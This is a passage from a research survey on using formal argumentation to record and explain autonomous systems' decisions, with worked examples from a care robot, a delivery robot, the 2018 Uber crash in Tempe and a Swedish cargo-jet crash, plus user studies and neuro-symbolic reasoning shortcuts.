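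Borg and Bex use a slightly different set, made up of the accepted arguments that defend the one in question, directly or through a chain. They leave out that argument unless it defends itself. For B the result is {D}. Without the priority, A and B would attack each other, so B would defend itself and the result would be {B, D}.

Under this method, an accepted argument that nothing attacks gets an empty explanation, which can still help an investigator. If the delivery robot's argument for steering right had an empty explanation, then nothing in its software counted against steering right, and the investigator would ask why the software had not generated an objection based on the cyclist.

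Neither method includes C in the answer, because C was defeated. But without C, a reader could mistake the radar for extra evidence, when the software needed it because reflections had cast doubt on the track. Fan and Toni's way of computing explanations keeps C by using dispute trees, in which one side puts forward B, the other side objects with C, and the first side replies with D. An investigator also needs to know about C because the next vehicle may meet the same reflections with no radar confirmation.

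### Why not continue?

Some questions are about the action the vehicle did not take. In *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments*, Fan and Toni offer an argument view and an attack view of why an argument fails. For A, the argument view would give B as the reason, and the attack view would give B's attack on A, which A could not counter with its own attack because of the priority. The attack view would help an investigator who suspects that the engineers ranked the rules badly.

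Borg and Bex explain an argument's rejection by listing every direct or indirect attacker that the accepted arguments do not attack. B attacks A directly, and D attacks it indirectly by defeating C, which would otherwise have protected A from B. The accepted arguments attack neither B nor D, so the answer to "why not continue?" is {B, D}.

A contrastive question names both outcomes, as in "why did it brake instead of continuing?" Borg and Bex call the actual outcome the fact and the alternative the foil. Their answer is the set of arguments shared by the explanation of why the software accepted the fact and the explanation of why it rejected the foil. For braking and continuing, that is {D} ∩ {B, D} = {D}. The vehicle braked instead of continuing because the radar showed the same motion. This answer identifies the deciding argument, but it would puzzle a reader who had not heard about the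 track. Using Fan and Toni's set for B would give {B, D} and avoid the problem.

Naming a foil is more useful in a larger graph. Borg and Bex illustrate this with an adapted version of a program that helps the Dutch police identify fraudulent web shops. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and if the shop's web address is suspicious, the program classifies the shop as fraudulent. There are two exceptions. If the complainant has withdrawn the complaint, the investigation stops unless the police already know the owner. If the address is registered with the chamber of commerce, the shop is cleared unless the registration was recently withdrawn. When a user asks why the shop is fraudulent, the method returns the arguments that counter both exceptions. When the user asks why it is fraudulent rather than covered by the exception for withdrawn complaints, the method returns only the argument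 about the complaint.

In this example, the arguments for and against each exception attack each other, and no priority settles the conflict. The graph has four preferred extensions, and the shop is fraudulent in only one of them. Borg and Bex's method can explain both why the program may accept that conclusion and why it may reject it. The braking example has the same problem if its priority is removed, since one preferred extension explains braking and the other explains continuing. A justification structure therefore has to record which extension the software acted on, because otherwise an operator could pick whichever explanation suited the company.

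People often leave the foil unstated, so a program has to guess it. Borg and Bex suggest using every argument that directly attacks the fact, although they note that no single strategy suits all applications. This strategy works badly here because the priority cancelled A's attack on B, leaving C as B's only direct attacker. The program would explain why the software braked rather than distrusting the track, but the person asking probably wanted to know why it braked rather than continuing.

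The record also has to include the foil, the alternative that the "why" question asks about. If the software never built an argument for swerving, that may be the investigation's most important finding.

### What if the radar had been silent?

An investigator can answer this by deleting D and recomputing the outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) defines an argument as necessary for a rejection if it is relevant to the rejected argument and deleting it makes the rejected argument acceptable. The previous section showed that the vehicle continues without D, so D was necessary for rejecting A. B was also necessary. C was not, because without C nothing attacks B and the vehicle still brakes.

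Deleting one argument at a time can mislead when there are backups. In the version where the radar and camera arguments both counter C, the vehicle still brakes if only one of them is deleted, so an investigator might conclude that neither sensor mattered. Deleting both would show that they did. The but-for test in law has the same problem. It treats an act as a cause of harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it, so it fails when two acts were each enough to cause the harm.

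*Beyond But-for Test* (2026) applies a theory of actual causality to argument graphs. In its model, each argument's label is a function of the labels of its attackers. To ask a counterfactual question, an investigator replaces one argument's function with a fixed label and recomputes the other labels. Investigators can then ask questions that they could not ask by deleting arguments. For example, they can force C to be "in" (accepted) and ask what would have happened if the software had distrusted the track despite the radar. An argument can also be "undecided", which means neither accepted nor rejected.

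| Question | Change to the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What if the radar had been silent? | Delete D | Accepts C and A, so the vehicle continues |
| What if the radar had been inconclusive? | Fix D as undecided | C, B and A become undecided, so there is no verdict |
| What if there had been no reflections? | Delete C | Accepts D and B, so the vehicle brakes |
| What if the software had distrusted the track anyway? | Fix C as in | Rejects B and accepts A, so the vehicle continues |

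Another approach is to look for a small change that produces a given result. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) credits Sakama (2014) with introducing counterfactual reasoning for these graphs, with questions of the form "if a were rejected, would b be accepted?" Sakama's method changes the framework as little as possible so that a is rejected.

All these methods operate on the graph, but the question was about the radar, and in a real vehicle losing the radar's data could do more than remove D. The software might build a new argument that the radar is faulty, or the tracker might also have used radar data, in which case B would change too. It is safer to remove the input premise, let the software rebuild its arguments from the remaining inputs, and then compute the extension. This requires a working copy of the rules and of any perception software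 that used the radar, not just the saved graph.

### A care robot that warns its patient

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives a complete worked example of using arguments to explain an action by a robot that assists an elderly patient. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage the patient if they have been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task.

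The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions. In the example, four are true: it is time for medication, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The robot has not yet given a warning.

A decision tree then scores every action on seven duties. A score of 1 means the action satisfies the duty to some degree, and 2 means it does so strongly. Scores of −1 and −2 mean it violates the duty to the same degrees. Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty here, so the system builds no argument for them. The other four actions score zero on the three duties left out of this table.

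| Action | Stay ready for work | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

To compare two actions, the robot subtracts one row of scores from the other and checks the differences against a principle with ten clauses. Each clause sets a minimum difference for every duty, and an action is preferable if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause. Clause 7, for example, requires the preferred action to do better on harm by at least 1, but allows it to do worse on doing good by up to 2. Warning beats charging under this clause because it does better on harm by 2 and equally well on doing good. Warning beats notifying under clause 5 because the two differ only on autonomy, where warning does less damage.

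Liao and colleagues translate all this into assumption-based argumentation. Each of the four actions has an assumption that its ethical consequences are acceptable, and an argument from that assumption to the action. Each comparison adds another argument. For example, clause 7 and the assumption that warning's consequences are acceptable together imply that charging's consequences are not. This conclusion is the contrary of the assumption behind charging, so the argument attacks the one for charging. The only extension contains four of the ten arguments: the one for warning, and the three that use warning to rule out charging, notifying and seeking a task.

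The argument for warning succeeded because nothing attacked it, so Borg and Bex's method would answer "Why did you warn?" with an empty set. Liao and colleagues get a better explanation from the scores, which show that reducing harm outweighed the failure to do good and the intrusion on the patient's autonomy. Their answer to "why not charge?" is that reducing harm by one degree, even with some loss of autonomy, is preferable to one degree of readiness. This answer omits that charging would also have violated the duty to minimise harm, so the gap on harm was 2, when clause 7 required only 1.

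The numbers also show a reviewer how close the decision was, which the sentence about harm outweighing other duties does not. On doing good, warning scores exactly 2 lower than seeking a task, which is the most that clause 7 allows. If the tree had scored seeking a task at 2 instead of 1 on that duty, no clause would have ranked either action above the other, and the arguments for both would have survived.

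The same method can settle conflicts between perceptions. In a second example, the robot receives inputs that its battery is low, that it is fully charged, and that it is abnormal. A low reading counts against a full one, but the reverse is true only if the battery is normal. The system therefore accepts that the battery is low. Charging now scores 2 for readiness, but the comparisons have the same results as before and the robot still warns the patient. An investigator could see from the record that the software received a "full" reading and why it rejected it.

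These arguments re-express a policy that machine learning partly produced. A learning program derived the ten clauses from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions, and the decision tree came from examples supplied by the project's ethicist. The original robot chose its action by sorting the options, not by using arguments. Liao and colleagues proved that the same actions can rank first under the argument-based translation as under the sorting. The translation also uses the same scores and clauses, so it is much better than a plausible story told afterwards. But it doesn't show why the tree gave the action of warning a score of −1 for autonomy, or which of the ethicists' cases led to clause 7. Liao and colleagues left the link between the clauses and the cases for future work.

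### Answering from a log of events

Other researchers get explanations from agents that have explicit reasons but do not set arguments against each other. A belief-desire-intention agent stores beliefs about its surroundings, desires (its long-term goals), and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). It has a library of prewritten plans, and a change in its beliefs can trigger a new plan. If the agent logs these events, a program can trace an action back to the belief or goal that led to it.

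Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) built a prototype of this kind, described in *The "Why Did You Do That?" Button*. They started from programmers' tools for debugging such agents, which use a trace of the program's execution to answer why-questions. An ordinary user would struggle with a raw trace, so their program selects the relevant events, then puts them into everyday language with a dictionary written for the application.

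*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* presents a design for a whole robot along these lines. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell had not yet implemented it in October 2022. The rover that changed course for Waypoint C comes from this paper. It patrols a nuclear waste store, taking radiation readings and keeping a set distance from the steel drums. All its sensor information passes through a central unit that contains the agent and an explainer. The explainer stores the raw readings alongside the beliefs the agent derived from them, so an investigator could compare the two.

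The design also covers actions the rover has not taken. An inspector might ask "why can't you go to Waypoint X?", where X is too close to a drum. The log doesn't contain the answer, because the rover never tried to go there. The explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, then reports the rule that blocks it. Luckcuck and colleagues intend this as a safety test before deployment, but an investigator could use the same dry run after an accident to check whether a rule that should have stopped the robot was working. Dry runs would require a change to the agent's reasoning cycle.

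A log and an argument graph help answer different questions. A log gives the order of events, which would help to distinguish slow reasoning from missing data. It also records why the agent adopted a plan, but it includes the agent's reasons for rejecting a plan only if the programmers chose to log them. An argument graph contains the objections to each option as part of its structure, but it doesn't include times unless someone adds them.

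It is less clear what people want to hear. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mention the goal of an action. For some actions, though, it helped to mention the condition that made the action possible. The researchers who ran the larger study thought their result might only reflect the greater length and detail of the preferred explanations.

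### Do people follow the arguments?

In Dung's framework, D fully restores B, giving it the same standing as an argument that nobody attacked. This is called reinstatement. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested it in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. They asked people how confident they were in a conclusion when it stood alone, when an argument defeated it, and when a further argument defeated the defeater. Confidence fell in the second case and only partly recovered in the third.

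An accident report that includes C is more complete than one that gives only B and D, but readers may trust the braking decision less after learning about the reflections, even though the matter is settled under the formal rules. Their caution may be justified, since the rule that radar cancels the doubt can itself be wrong.

Cramer and Guillaume (2019) used harder cases in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*. They gave participants twelve frameworks of three to eight arguments, written in ordinary language, with a diagram of the attacks. The two best predictors of people's judgements were the grounded extension and CF2, a more elaborate method that treats rings of arguments differently. CF2 matched the participants who used a more demanding strategy. These results are mildly encouraging for designers who choose the grounded extension for its speed, though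 judging eight arguments with a diagram is easier than judging hundreds.

Agreement with the formal rules does not show that an explanation helps people. Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019), in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, used a computer game to test whether explanations help. A player steers a character across a grid shared with eight software agents and loses fuel for each move, each collision and every ten seconds. When two paths conflict, rules on a printed sheet determine who gives way. In the easiest version, the higher-ranked character has right of way unless only the lower-ranked one is on a task. In the background, the software treats each conflict as a short dispute, in which "I outrank you" loses to "I am on a task", and the outcome determines whether the agent gives way.

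The 35 participants were students and staff at a university. Raymond and colleagues assigned each to one of three rule sets, with two, four or nine rules. Each participant played one round with hints and one without, in alternating order. A hint gave the winning argument and a losing one, so it showed both why one side won and what it won against. Players could see all the facts they needed in both rounds.

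| | Two rules (11 players) | Four rules (12 players) | Nine rules (12 players) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with hints | Lower than without (p = 0.03) | No separate comparison reported | Higher than without (p = 0.019) |
| Opinions in interviews | 6 found the hints not useful | 4 found them not useful, 5 used them to check their own reasoning | 9 found them very useful and relied on them |

Hints reduced collisions more with nine rules than with two (p = 0.002) or four (p = 0.008). The effect on time was weaker. The three groups did not differ significantly in an overall test (p = 0.16), although hints seemed to save more time with nine rules than with two in a direct comparison (p = 0.04).

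The groups were small, and Raymond and colleagues ran many one-sided tests, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The pattern is still believable, because people need help applying nine rules under time pressure but can apply two in their heads, in which case a hint adds nothing and reading it may slow them down.

The result applies only partly to accident investigation. The hints appeared before the player had to move, and the winning argument showed who should give way, so the hints served as advice as well as explanation. The software agents also followed the rules perfectly, so a player did well by trusting them. An investigator has more time than these players, but has to consider that a rule, a priority or a premise in the record may be wrong. To test whether argument records help investigators find such errors, researchers would have to plant a fault in the rules or the inputs and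 measure how often readers find it.

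## What does argument-based analysis show about real accidents?

Researchers have applied argument-based methods to at least two fatal accidents: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the crash of a cargo jet in Sweden. Neither machine chose its actions by building arguments, so neither left a justification structure. The researchers wrote the arguments afterwards to see what an argument-based system could have concluded in the same situation. Their work tests whether using arguments can identify the fault in a real accident, so it is only indirect evidence that a recorded justification would help an investigator.

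### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

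The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Investigators built this timeline from data the car recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
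| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer round her, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

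NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predictions were poor. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its classification. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, but it gave an object classified as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

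By 1.2 seconds before impact, the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, another rule allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking couldn't prevent it, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

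The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against the complacency that automation encourages, and it traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian, who crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired.

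### Two reasoners and an adjudicator

Giancola and colleagues asked whether a different kind of software could have prevented the crash. They set five requirements for an automated reasoner. It should be able to withdraw conclusions, cope with inconsistent information, and represent degrees of belief. Its arguments should set out each inference, and it should be able to reason about what the people in a situation know, believe and perceive.

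They illustrate the last requirement with a driver who wants to merge into heavy traffic. Another driver makes eye contact and flashes his headlights. The signal has no formal meaning, but the first driver infers that the other has seen her, understands what she wants and intends to let her in.

The group expresses such inferences in what it calls cognitive calculi, which are logics with operators for believing, perceiving, intending and so on, and rules for using them in proofs. The first calculus was purely deductive, so the group developed an inductive version that gives each belief a strength factor on a 13-level scale. Zero means evenly balanced, 1 means "more likely than not" and 2 means "likely".

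The proposed car contains several reasoners, each of which argues for an action, and an adjudicator that settles disagreements. For the Tempe accident, Giancola and colleagues sketched two reasoners. r₁ works as Uber's system did, while r₂ keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

| Moment | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Radar first detects the pedestrian | She is stationary (strength 1), so there will be no collision | The same |
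| Lidar first detects her | She is stationary (1), so there will be no collision | She is moving (2) and does not perceive the car (2), so there will be a collision (2) |
| Shortly afterwards | No need to brake (1) | Brake (2) |

The adjudicator compares the strengths and chooses braking. Giancola and colleagues gave r₂'s beliefs a higher strength because they rest on several observations, while r₁'s each rest on only one.

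The group's theorem prover took 0.35 seconds to produce r₁'s argument and 0.32 seconds to produce r₂'s. Lidar first detected the pedestrian 5.2 seconds before the crash, so even the slower argument would have left 4.85 seconds. Giancola and colleagues thought it reasonable to believe that the car could have avoided her in that time by some combination of steering and braking.

### Was 4.85 seconds enough?

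It was more than enough. At 44 mph (19.7 m/s), a car covers about 95 metres in 4.85 seconds. The NTSB put the car 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, which implies about 93 metres at 4.85 seconds.

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in *v*²/2*a*. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², that is 28 metres. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which raises the stopping distance to about 41 metres. The car could have stopped with more than 50 metres to spare. A steady deceleration of just over 2 m/s² would also have stopped it in time, and such gentle braking would not have triggered the one-second delay.

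The same calculation shows that the theorem prover's speed matters less than it seems to. Under Uber's limits, the car could have started braking as late as about two seconds before impact and still stopped short of the pedestrian. A reasoner that took three seconds would have been just about fast enough if it started from the right premises.

### Where the reconstruction is weak

The main technical limitation, which Giancola and colleagues acknowledge, is that no automated reasoner could yet generate the full arguments in the inductive calculus, so they ran simplified versions in their deductive prover. The published proofs are sketches, and the reported run times are for one pedestrian and premises that people had already written. A real car would have to produce the premises from sensor data and deal with many objects at once.

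The premises are a bigger problem. According to the NTSB's timeline, the system could not determine the object's velocity when lidar first detected it. The only previous observation came from radar, 0.4 seconds earlier. At walking pace, the woman would have moved about half a metre in that time, and a reasoner would have had to detect that shift by comparing readings from two sensors. It is hard to see how r₂ could already have reached "likely" for the belief that she was moving.

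The premise that she did not perceive the car has even less evidence to support it. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, and she looks towards the car about one second before. The published data do not show where she was looking three seconds earlier.

The conclusion would still hold if the decision had come later. Suppose r₂ had waited until 3.9 seconds before impact, when lidar had been observing her for 1.3 seconds and she had probably walked about two metres. After another 0.35 seconds for the proof, the car would have been about 67 metres away, well over its stopping distance.

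The strengths matter more, because if both reasoners had held their beliefs at strength 1, neither argument would have outweighed the other. After the NTSB had published its account of the crash, Giancola and colleagues chose the strengths and designed r₂ to keep the information that Uber's system discarded. This is a reasonable way to illustrate a design, but it can't show that the design would have made the right decision without hindsight.

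It also leaves out the problem that led Uber to delay braking. A car that brakes for every object that might be moving into its path would have avoided this crash, but it would also brake for many harmless objects. Giancola and colleagues report no rate of false braking. Unnecessary braking is also dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test vehicle, though the NTSB does not say that false braking caused any of these. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so a fair test would run r₂ on recordings of those trips and count how often it called for braking.

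A system that doesn't use arguments could also have prevented this crash. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was in control. Volvo later simulated how that braking would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

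### What the two arguments show about the fault

The reconstruction is more useful for locating the fault. The two reasoners start with the same belief and differ on one premise, whether the pedestrian is stationary. An investigator who compared their arguments could start by asking why r₁ treated her as stationary, before examining the braking rules, and would find that r₁ had no earlier positions for her.

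In the terms of the braking example, the system needed an undercutting defeater. A lack of earlier positions is not evidence that an object is standing still, so the reclassification should have blocked that inference. Uber fixed this after the crash by keeping an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

The NTSB found this fault without any argument-based justifications. Uber's system, which was not a single network turning camera images into steering commands, recorded its classifications, predicted paths and plans, so investigators could see where the predictions had gone wrong. To understand why, they also needed to know how the software treated reclassified objects. The group responsible for this part of the investigation included a senior manager from Uber's self-driving division. A justification structure could have put the reason in the car's own record, which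 would matter more if a manufacturer were less cooperative.

Changing other parts of the system would also have changed the outcome.

| Change | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Updated software that keeps earlier positions | Braking starts more than 4 seconds before impact | Uber's rerun of the crash data, with several other changes included |
| Emergency braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits | Impact at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 | Estimate from the speeds in the timeline |
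| Volvo's emergency braking left on | No collision in 17 of 20 variations | Volvo's simulation |
| An attentive operator | Collision probably avoided or less severe | NTSB finding |

The second change requires altering two of Uber's rules. Removing only the one-second delay would have made the alert come earlier, but the system still could not have braked hard, because Uber did not allow hard braking just to soften an unavoidable collision.

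Giancola and colleagues' arguments cover only the first change. Their account leaves out the operator and the deliberate delay in braking, so anyone who relied on it would miss the NTSB's probable cause. A fuller analysis would need arguments about people and organisations as well as objects on the road. *Modelling Cause-in-Fact in Legal Cases through Defeasible Argumentation*, by Pisano, Prakken and colleagues, proposes a method that might suit this task. They look for the set of arguments that help justify a conclusion, which could include several causes at once.

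### A jet with conflicting attitude readings

In the Swedish crash, inconsistent measurements of a jet's attitude (its orientation relative to the horizon) led to both pilots' deaths. Bringsjord, Giancola and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Culturally Aware Social Robots That Carry Humans Inside Them*, formalised the situation in OSCAR, Pollock's program. They report that OSCAR quickly produced a partial solution to the dilemma the pilots could not resolve.

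Such a dilemma is hard for a system like OSCAR. Suppose, to simplify, that the captain's display shows the nose rising and the co-pilot's shows it level. The two displays support arguments that rebut each other. If the arguments are equally strong, the program can accept neither conclusion, although it can still conclude that the displays disagree.

A third instrument that agrees with the co-pilot's would not resolve the conflict by itself, because the argument from the captain's display would still rebut the arguments from the other two. The designers would need another rule, such as one that treats an instrument as unreliable when two others contradict it. That rule would undercut the argument from the captain's display and leave the conclusion that the nose is level.

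Even then, the program would have found only the aircraft's attitude. To help the crew, it might also have needed to work out that the captain believed the nose was rising because he was looking at the faulty display. Bringsjord and colleagues judged that OSCAR did not meet their requirements and sketched a solution in the more expressive inductive calculus, which can represent beliefs and perceptions. Their proposal also draws on social and cultural aspects of the aircraft they would like engineers to build. As in the Tempe case, they knew how the accident had ended. Finding a partial solution with a program also does not show that the pilots could have used it in time.

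The group has since built some of the software it lacked for the Tempe reconstruction. The dissertation *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* describes one such program, ShadowAdjudicator, which automatically generates proofs in the inductive calculus. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider an agent that must solve an ethical problem using information from several other agents.

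*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2024) uses ShadowAdjudicator to judge competing arguments over time, so that new information can change the ruling. It also tries to connect this reasoning to perception. After three decades in the field, its lead author knew of only a handful of systems that properly combine automated reasoning with attention and perception. The paper's three demonstrations are the three-door Monty Hall puzzle, simulations involving a robot, and a simulation using a computer model of human attention and perception. They address the lack of working software, but they are weaker evidence about accidents than a test on recorded crash data would be.

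### Deciding which subsystem to trust

Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, addresses how a vehicle should decide which of its parts to rely on when they produce conflicting information. Her architecture translates the output of each subsystem into simple statements. Monitors check these statements against rules of common sense and safe driving, and give judgements with reasons. If the judgements conflict, a program called the synthesiser builds an argument tree and uses ranked priorities to decide between them.

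The priorities are the passenger's safety, the passenger's sense of safety, comfort and efficiency, in that order. Gilpin implemented only the first. It requires the vehicle to keep a steady speed and direction from one moment to the next, and to have no threats nearby. She defines a threat as an object that is moving, near and large:

threat(*x*) ⇔ moving(*x*) ∧ near(*x*) ∧ large(*x*)

The argument tree breaks these requirements into conditions that the synthesiser can check. The tree keeps the reasons separate, so someone can add or remove one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

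Gilpin tested the architecture on a version of the Tempe crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

| Subsystem | Information | Monitor's judgement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | The same object is a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object | Unreasonable | Discount |
| Lidar | A large object is moving across the road | Reasonable | Avoid |
| Braking, steering and power | The car has been moving fast in a straight line | Reasonable | Proceed |

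The lidar object met all three conditions for a threat, so the synthesiser gave lidar priority over vision. It recommended veering and slowing down because the car was going too fast to stop suddenly. The vision system did not classify the object consistently, but it kept detecting something in the road, and the synthesiser could still use that as evidence.

However, the simulation doesn't match the NTSB's final account. Gilpin used the agency's preliminary report and represented the vision system's labels as switching between three categories. CARLA could not simulate someone walking with a bicycle, so she also adjusted the lidar data by hand. In the NTSB's later timeline, the unstable classifications came from lidar, the subsystem the synthesiser relied on.

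Gilpin says that users can query the tree for counterfactual explanations, but she doesn't work through one for Tempe. A simple one is to remove "moving" from the description of the lidar object. The object then no longer counts as a threat, and the synthesiser has no reason to avoid it. Gilpin's reconstruction therefore depends on the same premise as Giancola and colleagues' r₂. Uber's system treated the pedestrian as static at several points before the crash, so in both cases the researchers supplied a premise that the real system had failed to establish.

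The query also exposes two gaps in the rules. A person standing still in the road would not count as a threat under this definition. The list of priorities also does not mention people outside the vehicle, although the person who died in Tempe was a pedestrian and the operator was unhurt. One advantage of writing the rules down is that an investigator could find both omissions by reading them.

Gilpin also ran a larger test on nuScenes, a collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore. She mislabelled or resized half the objects in each frame, then checked whether the architecture could find the errors. The results are averages over ten runs on 18,538 labelled objects.

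| Method | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesiser | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Synthesiser with the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The synthesiser reduced both kinds of mistake. Each row adds up to 100%, so the percentages appear to be shares of all the objects, only about half of which were unaltered. If so, even the best version wrongly flagged nearly one in ten unaltered objects. That false alarm rate could be acceptable when engineers are reviewing data after a drive, but it would cause trouble if each alarm could make the car brake.

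One of Gilpin's examples also shows that the system can find an error and still draw a dangerous conclusion from it. She changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", and the monitor correctly flagged the object as too tall to be a cone. But according to the explanation, the system is ignoring objects detected to the right, where the pedestrian was.

Each inserted error affected a single frame. Gilpin left out errors lasting several frames because creating them would have required careful tracking of each object. The test therefore did not include the kind of error that occurred in Tempe, where the system lost track of a pedestrian's movement over more than four seconds.

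## What can a recorded argument settle, and what can it hide?

The researchers who reconstructed the Tempe crash knew what had gone wrong before they wrote their arguments. An investigator with a real justification structure would have to work from the record to the fault. Different faults leave different signs, but confirming any fault requires evidence from outside the record.

| Failure | Sign in the record | Further evidence needed |
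|---|---|---|
| False input premise | An accepted argument depends on a statement such as "the object is stationary", and nothing else need look wrong | Footage or witnesses, and the sensor data the software received |
| Missing rule | The relevant premise is there, but no argument uses it | The full set of rules, and a rerun with the missing rule added |
| Counterargument not built in time | Its premises arrived before the action, but the argument is absent or has a later time stamp | Times for each premise and argument, and a rerun without the deadline |
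| Wrong priority | The record has arguments for both actions, and a ranking decided between them | The engineers' reasons for the ranking, the relevant law, and a rerun with the ranking reversed |
| Action chosen but not carried out | The accepted argument supports braking, but the vehicle did not brake | Commands to the brakes, brake pressure, wheel speeds and an inspection of the hardware |

Different faults can leave the same gap in the record. Suppose the delivery robot's record contains no argument against steering right. The software may have had no rule about overtaking cyclists, it may have run out of time, or its perception software may never have reported the cyclist. If the record contains the premise "a cyclist is approaching on the right", the perception software did report the cyclist. The investigator can then rerun the software without a deadline. If the missing argument appears,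 the software was too slow, and if it never appears, the rules were incomplete.

A recorded argument can have no gaps and still give one reason the wrong priority over another. Rerunning the system with that ranking reversed would show whether the ranking changed the decision, but whether the ranking was wrong depends on the law and on what risks people accept.

The argument record may contain no errors even when the vehicle fails to carry out the chosen action. In the typical design that Dennis and colleagues describe, an agent makes the high-level choices, while a conventional control system handles the fast loops between sensors and motors. Such a vehicle could swerve because of an automatic response in the control system that no argument covered.

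### Premises from a trained network

The main objection to argument-based records is that, in a modern vehicle or robot, the premises come from trained perception networks. The record might contain "the object was classified as stationary" with no argument behind it. Explaining why the network classified the object that way is then as hard as explaining the decision of a learned controller. The recorded arguments may be readable but leave the part that failed unexplained.

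The premise may not even mean what its name suggests. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this problem in systems where a trained network turns sensor data into named concepts and written rules reason about those concepts. Suppose engineers train such a system only on whether the car should stop, which it must do for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network reports "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops when it should, so training never corrects the mistake. The system would then explain a stop by citing a red light that wasn't there. Reaching the right action through the wrong concepts is called a reasoning shortcut.

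Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formula for how many ways a network can get every training answer right. Let *g* be a true situation, α a mapping from true situations to the concepts the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an action. The number is

Σ_α **1**{β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data}

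where **1** counts a mapping if the condition holds and ignores it otherwise. The driving example has four situations: a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. The network has to report "neither" correctly, but it can report each of the other three as any of the three that require a stop. That gives 3³ = 27 mappings, and only one is right.

Requiring each reported concept to depend only on its real counterpart rules out the other 26, provided that the training data include all four situations. But if pedestrians appeared in training only at red lights, a pedestrian detector that never detected anyone would still pass.

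The same paper tested a system of this type on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes described by 21 yes-or-no concepts. The system's rules guaranteed that the chosen actions complied with safety constraints. The paper measured performance by F1 score, which penalises both misses and false detections and has a maximum of 100. Trained on actions alone, the system scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. Training it on concept labels as well raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. The reasons this system gave an investigator would often contain false statements, even when the action was right.

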